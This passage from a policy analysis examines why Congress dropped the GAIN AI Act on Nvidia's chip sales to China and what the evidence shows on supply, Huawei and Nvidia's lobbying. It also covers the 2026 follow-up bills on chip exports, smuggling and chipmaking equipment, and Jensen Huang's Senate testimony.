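Nvidia also hired BGR Government Affairs (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, which registered as working for Nvidia from 14 August, more than two weeks before the bill appeared, and reported $120,000 in fees for the fourth quarter. Two of the five lobbyists on the account had been senior aides to Wicker, and two had worked for a president on relations with Congress. The filing describes the subject of their lobbying only as semiconductor trade and AI. Wicker nevertheless put the provision in his own package of amendments to the defense bill, according to Akin, and it was still there when the Senate passed the bill.

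Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill and spent more on lobbying in 2025 than Nvidia did, but the bill was still dropped. Issue One gives Microsoft's spending as $10.1 million, about twice Nvidia's, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Amazon's at $17.89 million. Those totals cover all of the two companies' federal lobbying, and a company that endorses a bill may not spend much effort on it. Nvidia had far more at stake in this bill and had the support of trade associations.

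House procedure made the bill easy to drop, but does not explain why negotiators dropped it. The FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese military technologies, was also in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's. Even so, one of Nextgov/FCW's sources was "pretty optimistic and confident" that it would survive.

The reported difference is the White House's opposition. Several sources described it to two news organizations before the removal and named the House majority leader among those officials had called. The White House could not dictate the defense bill's text, however. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Sacks and Scalise were trying during the same weeks to add a block on state AI laws to the bill. They failed, and Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for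 this to fit", according to Quartz. Keeping the GAIN AI Act out was easier because a provision needs the agreement of both chambers, so either one can block it.

Nvidia's influence probably mattered most inside the administration. Axios reported that Huang had convinced key officials that America gained when one of its own companies served the Chinese market. Lobbying totals don't measure that kind of persuasion. But officials rejected his request that Trump discuss AI chip sales with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and senior Cabinet members opposed selling even a weakened Blackwell chip to China. The administration also had its own market-share strategy and deals to defend. The best-supported explanation for the measure's removal is White House pressure on the House, which had never adopted it. The public record doesn't show whether the White House would have pressed as hard without Huang.

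### The result for Microsoft and Amazon

Bloomberg counted the outcome as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon, because the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. They also lost a proposed exemption for trusted companies, which was in the revised text that Axios reported on in November. Axios said both companies liked the changes. Without the exemption, they still had to apply for a licence to equip a data center in a country such as the UAE. Microsoft had shown that it could get one, so for the time being it still had access, but with less convenience and certainty than the exemption would have given it.

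The existing licence rules stayed in place after the GAIN AI Act was dropped, so the administration still decided whether Nvidia could sell its best chips in China. It was then considering whether to allow exports of the H200. The act's supporters pursued other measures in Congress. In February 2026, Warren described a new bill with Banks, which included a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China, as a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, Axios reported. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that by August the Senate had attached three bills on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment to its next defense bill, and that their supporters were again lobbying Johnson and Scalise.

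## What the two sides disputed, and what the evidence shows

Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act before it became law, so its effects were never tested. But much of the dispute was about chip supply and the Chinese market, and new evidence on both emerged in 2026. Nvidia restarted and then stopped licensed sales of a powerful chip to China, and a leading Chinese AI lab reported running one of its models partly on Huawei's chips. Meanwhile, Congress turned to bills that would restrict chip exports to China whether or not American buyers wanted the chips.

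### Did sales to China take chips from American buyers?

Huang said on the August 2025 earnings call that everything was sold out. In September, Nvidia denied that its foreign sales, which included the H20, took anything from Americans. Both statements could be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A chipmaker can have a buyer for every chip and still deliver each one within normal lead times, in which case it would have had no backlog under S. 3150.

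A better test is whether a chip for China uses up something that a chip for an American buyer also needs. ARI's evidence on shared memory and packaging suggests that it does, but only for chips that haven't been made yet. An H20 in a warehouse has already used its memory and packaging slot, so selling it to a Chinese firm deprives an American buyer only if that buyer wants an H20, and most American companies wanted something better. Nvidia's denial is therefore more plausible for stock it already held than for new production.

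H200 sales to China involved new production. Trump reversed course in December 2025 and let Chinese companies buy the chip. By March 2026 Nvidia had confirmed an order and was restarting manufacturing, according to 3DTested. Like Blackwell chips, H200s need stacked memory and advanced packaging. If packaging capacity was still as scarce as ARI had expected, the Chinese order probably took some that another customer could have used. But that customer might not have been American, since Nvidia sells worldwide, and a plant may not be able to switch immediately from packaging one generation of chip to packaging the next.

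The buyers' own statements suggest otherwise. If Microsoft lacked space and power rather than processors, as its chief financial officer had said, extra chips would not have helped it much. A start-up that wanted a few hundred chips might have had space for them and still been waiting, but there is much less public evidence about start-ups because they don't hold earnings calls.

Nvidia may also have had few chips to redirect to American buyers when negotiators dropped the bill in early December 2025. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who met Huang that week, told reporters that Nvidia "currently do not sell chips in China", Fortune reported. He presumably meant advanced AI chips. If he was right, the bill's value to American buyers depended on which sales the administration would license next.

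The claim that new chips for China used scarce capacity is credible, but nobody has shown publicly that those chips lengthened the wait of any particular American buyer. Nvidia's order records could settle most of the dispute by showing when each American customer ordered, what delivery date Nvidia promised and when the chips arrived. Records from the packaging plants and memory makers would show how much capacity went to chips for China. The bill's certifications would have revealed some of this information.

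The answer also determines whether the bill would have delayed the exports it covered or blocked them. With ample supply, it would have only delayed them. In the market Huang described in August 2025, a company with many customers and no spare stock would have struggled to avoid late American orders for long, so the bill would probably have blocked those exports much of the time, allowing them only when Nvidia caught up on its American orders.

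Such a ban would at least have fit the bill's purpose for newly made H200s, since stopping production for China could free capacity. But the backlog test did not distinguish new chips from old stock. A late order for Blackwell chips could have blocked exports of unwanted H20s already in stock without getting Blackwells to American buyers any sooner.

### Do limits on American sales strengthen Huawei?

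The administration argued that every American chip a Chinese firm buys deprives Huawei of a sale. That is true only if Huawei has a chip to sell in its place or can make one soon.

Huawei's capacity still looks small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power.

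A comparison of two sites can't measure a whole country's computing power, and Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. The reason for the gap matters more here than its size. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a Chinese company that buys an H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Refusing the sale would then leave China with less computing power in the short run, and Huawei would gain little except more bargaining power on price.

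Over a longer period the administration's argument is stronger. Customers who can't count on Nvidia have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and they may not come back once they have. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has partly made this switch. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Handling that traffic is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, so the statement does not show that DeepSeek can train its models on Huawei hardware. But the lab also published the code it uses, which should make switching cheaper for other companies.

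American restrictions can't fully explain that shift, because it continued in a year when Washington was allowing H200 sales. Beijing also influenced sales. 3DTested describes a few months of uncertainty from Beijing between Trump's decision and Nvidia's first confirmed order. Even when Washington licenses sales, a Chinese government that wants its own chip industry to grow can hold back purchases.

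Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China, although Washington still allowed the sales case by case. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet it took in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Chinese customers evidently still buy American chips when both governments let them.

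Faisal does not explain why the H200 sales stopped. If Chinese officials discouraged the purchases, a more permissive American policy would have done little to hold the market. If Nvidia withdrew because of political trouble in Washington, American politics had the effect that opponents of the GAIN AI Act feared the bill would have. Congress had released information on the Commerce Department's approvals of Nvidia and AMD sales by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). More may come out on 17 December, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee. The committee authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear, CBS News reported, though Lutnick wrote that he would attend.

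Huawei's sales records would be the best evidence on whether Nvidia's sales displaced Huawei's. Nvidia was taking Huawei's customers if Huawei's chips went unsold while the H200 was available and sold out afterward, but not if Huawei sold everything it made throughout. For now, Huawei's limited output counts against the idea that each Nvidia sale replaces a Huawei sale, while DeepSeek's published code supports the longer-term worry. The seriousness of that worry depends on how many chips Chinese factories can learn to make, and the GAIN AI Act did not address the machines they would need.

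### Was priority for American buyers the right tool?

A priority rule makes China's access to chips depend on American demand. It can block the sale of a chip that poses no danger because American buyers are waiting for it, but it provides no grounds for withholding a chip that might help the Chinese military if Americans don't want it. The GAIN AI Act left the decision to refuse a sale on security grounds to the administration, which wanted to sell.

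In 2026 Congress turned to three bills that address China's access directly:

| Bill | What it targets | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of the strongest chips to China and other countries of concern, and Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
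| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines | Restrict sales and servicing of equipment to China, with 150 days for partner countries to align their own controls |

None of the main provisions that Faisal describes depends on whether an American buyer wants the chip.

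The MATCH Act bears most directly on the argument about Huawei. Its main targets are ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If Huawei's weakness is output, keeping such machines out of China could stop it from filling the gap that an American chip ban leaves. Negotiators replaced a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML and others get American permission first. The bill still depends on foreign governments. China has also criticized it, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

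The new approach is in one respect looser than the GAIN AI Act. The older bill covered chips down to the H20, while the AI OVERWATCH Act bans only Blackwell-class chips. Weaker advanced chips such as the H200 could still go to China under licence unless Congress acted within its 30 days. The ban is also temporary. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that senators had cut it from two years to 18 months. An expiring ban at least addresses the chip industry's complaint about thresholds fixed in law.

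### Why Congress moved, and where the bills stand

In March 2026 a group of senators from both parties asked the Commerce Department to suspend Nvidia's export licences for China and its intermediaries, arguing that press reports of smuggling contradicted Huang's claims that nobody was diverting chips. Nvidia replied that enforcement was "rigorous and effective", according to 3DTested. On 11 June Warren and other members of the Banking Committee called for a committee vote on the chip legislation (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). Huang had declined to testify that day.

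By the autumn the inquiry had become a scandal for Nvidia, and Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he told its chair, the South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In his opening statement, Scott also raised reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

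A priority rule would have done little about either practice. A Malaysian company that lawfully buys chips and rents them to Chinese users is not a buyer from a country of concern. As attention shifted from Nvidia's open sales to the chips reaching China by other routes, tracking chips and limiting their remote use became more relevant than priority for U.S. buyers.

The bills had a better start in Congress than the GAIN AI Act. By mid-July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with support from both parties, and they were due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, according to *Tech*. But Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defense bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The full Senate had apparently still not passed its bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia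 Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft.

On 3 December, shortly before the hearing began, Scott agreed to let the three bills join the defense package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the final signature the negotiators needed, Faisal reported. It was the first time Scott had signaled support for the measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 4 December, the final text was expected within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

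The administration had shown little enthusiasm. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A year earlier, the White House had used the final negotiations to get the GAIN AI Act removed. To do the same this time, it would have to undo an agreement the leaders of both chambers had already made.

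*Tech* reported significant opposition to all three bills across the technology industry, but neither it nor Faisal names Microsoft as a supporter or opponent. Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act is weak evidence of its view of these bills. That act would have given American cloud providers priority over Nvidia's Chinese customers in buying chips, whereas limits on remote use could cause cloud providers to lose some Chinese customers.

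Nvidia has adopted part of what the Chip Security Act would require. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The policy covers only some customers, and Nvidia could withdraw it. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang endorses none of the three bills. He commits Nvidia to complying with whatever policy the government sets and concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is more modest than the company's position in March.

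### Banks and Huang on the GAIN AI Act

Huang also wrote in his testimony that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, a principle close to the one behind the GAIN AI Act. At the hearing, Banks asked how that fitted with the previous year's campaign. According to Faisal, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang answered that he did not recall the comment. Faisal does not make clear which comment Huang meant.

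Banks's figure roughly matches Nvidia's spending on all federal lobbying in 2025, so it includes work on other subjects. The principle was not new either. The Next Web reported that in December 2025, the month Congress dropped the bill, Huang told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" and that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could.

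Huang's two views are consistent. His principle concerns the most advanced chips, so Nvidia could honor it by serving Americans first with Blackwell while selling the H200 to China. The GAIN AI Act could have blocked the H200 sale too, and it would have made priority for Americans a legal duty rather than a company policy. An American customer who suspected Nvidia of serving China first could then have cited the law instead of having to take the company's word.
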